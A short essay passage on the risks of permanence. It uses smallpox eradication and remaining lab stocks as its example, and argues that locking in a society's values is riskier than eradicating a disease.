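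Even this success made people more dependent on the disease staying eradicated. Countries stopped routine vaccination once the disease had gone, so most people born since then have no immunity. Two laboratories still officially hold the virus, and an escape could do more harm now than when most people were vaccinated.

Some people would also like to make good institutions permanent. Finnveden and colleagues note that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. A permanent ban on a terrible weapon might also be worth having. But fixing a society's values permanently is much riskier than eradicating a disease, because people can be confident but wrong about values. If an eighteenth-century empire could have made its laws permanent, it might have preserved slavery.
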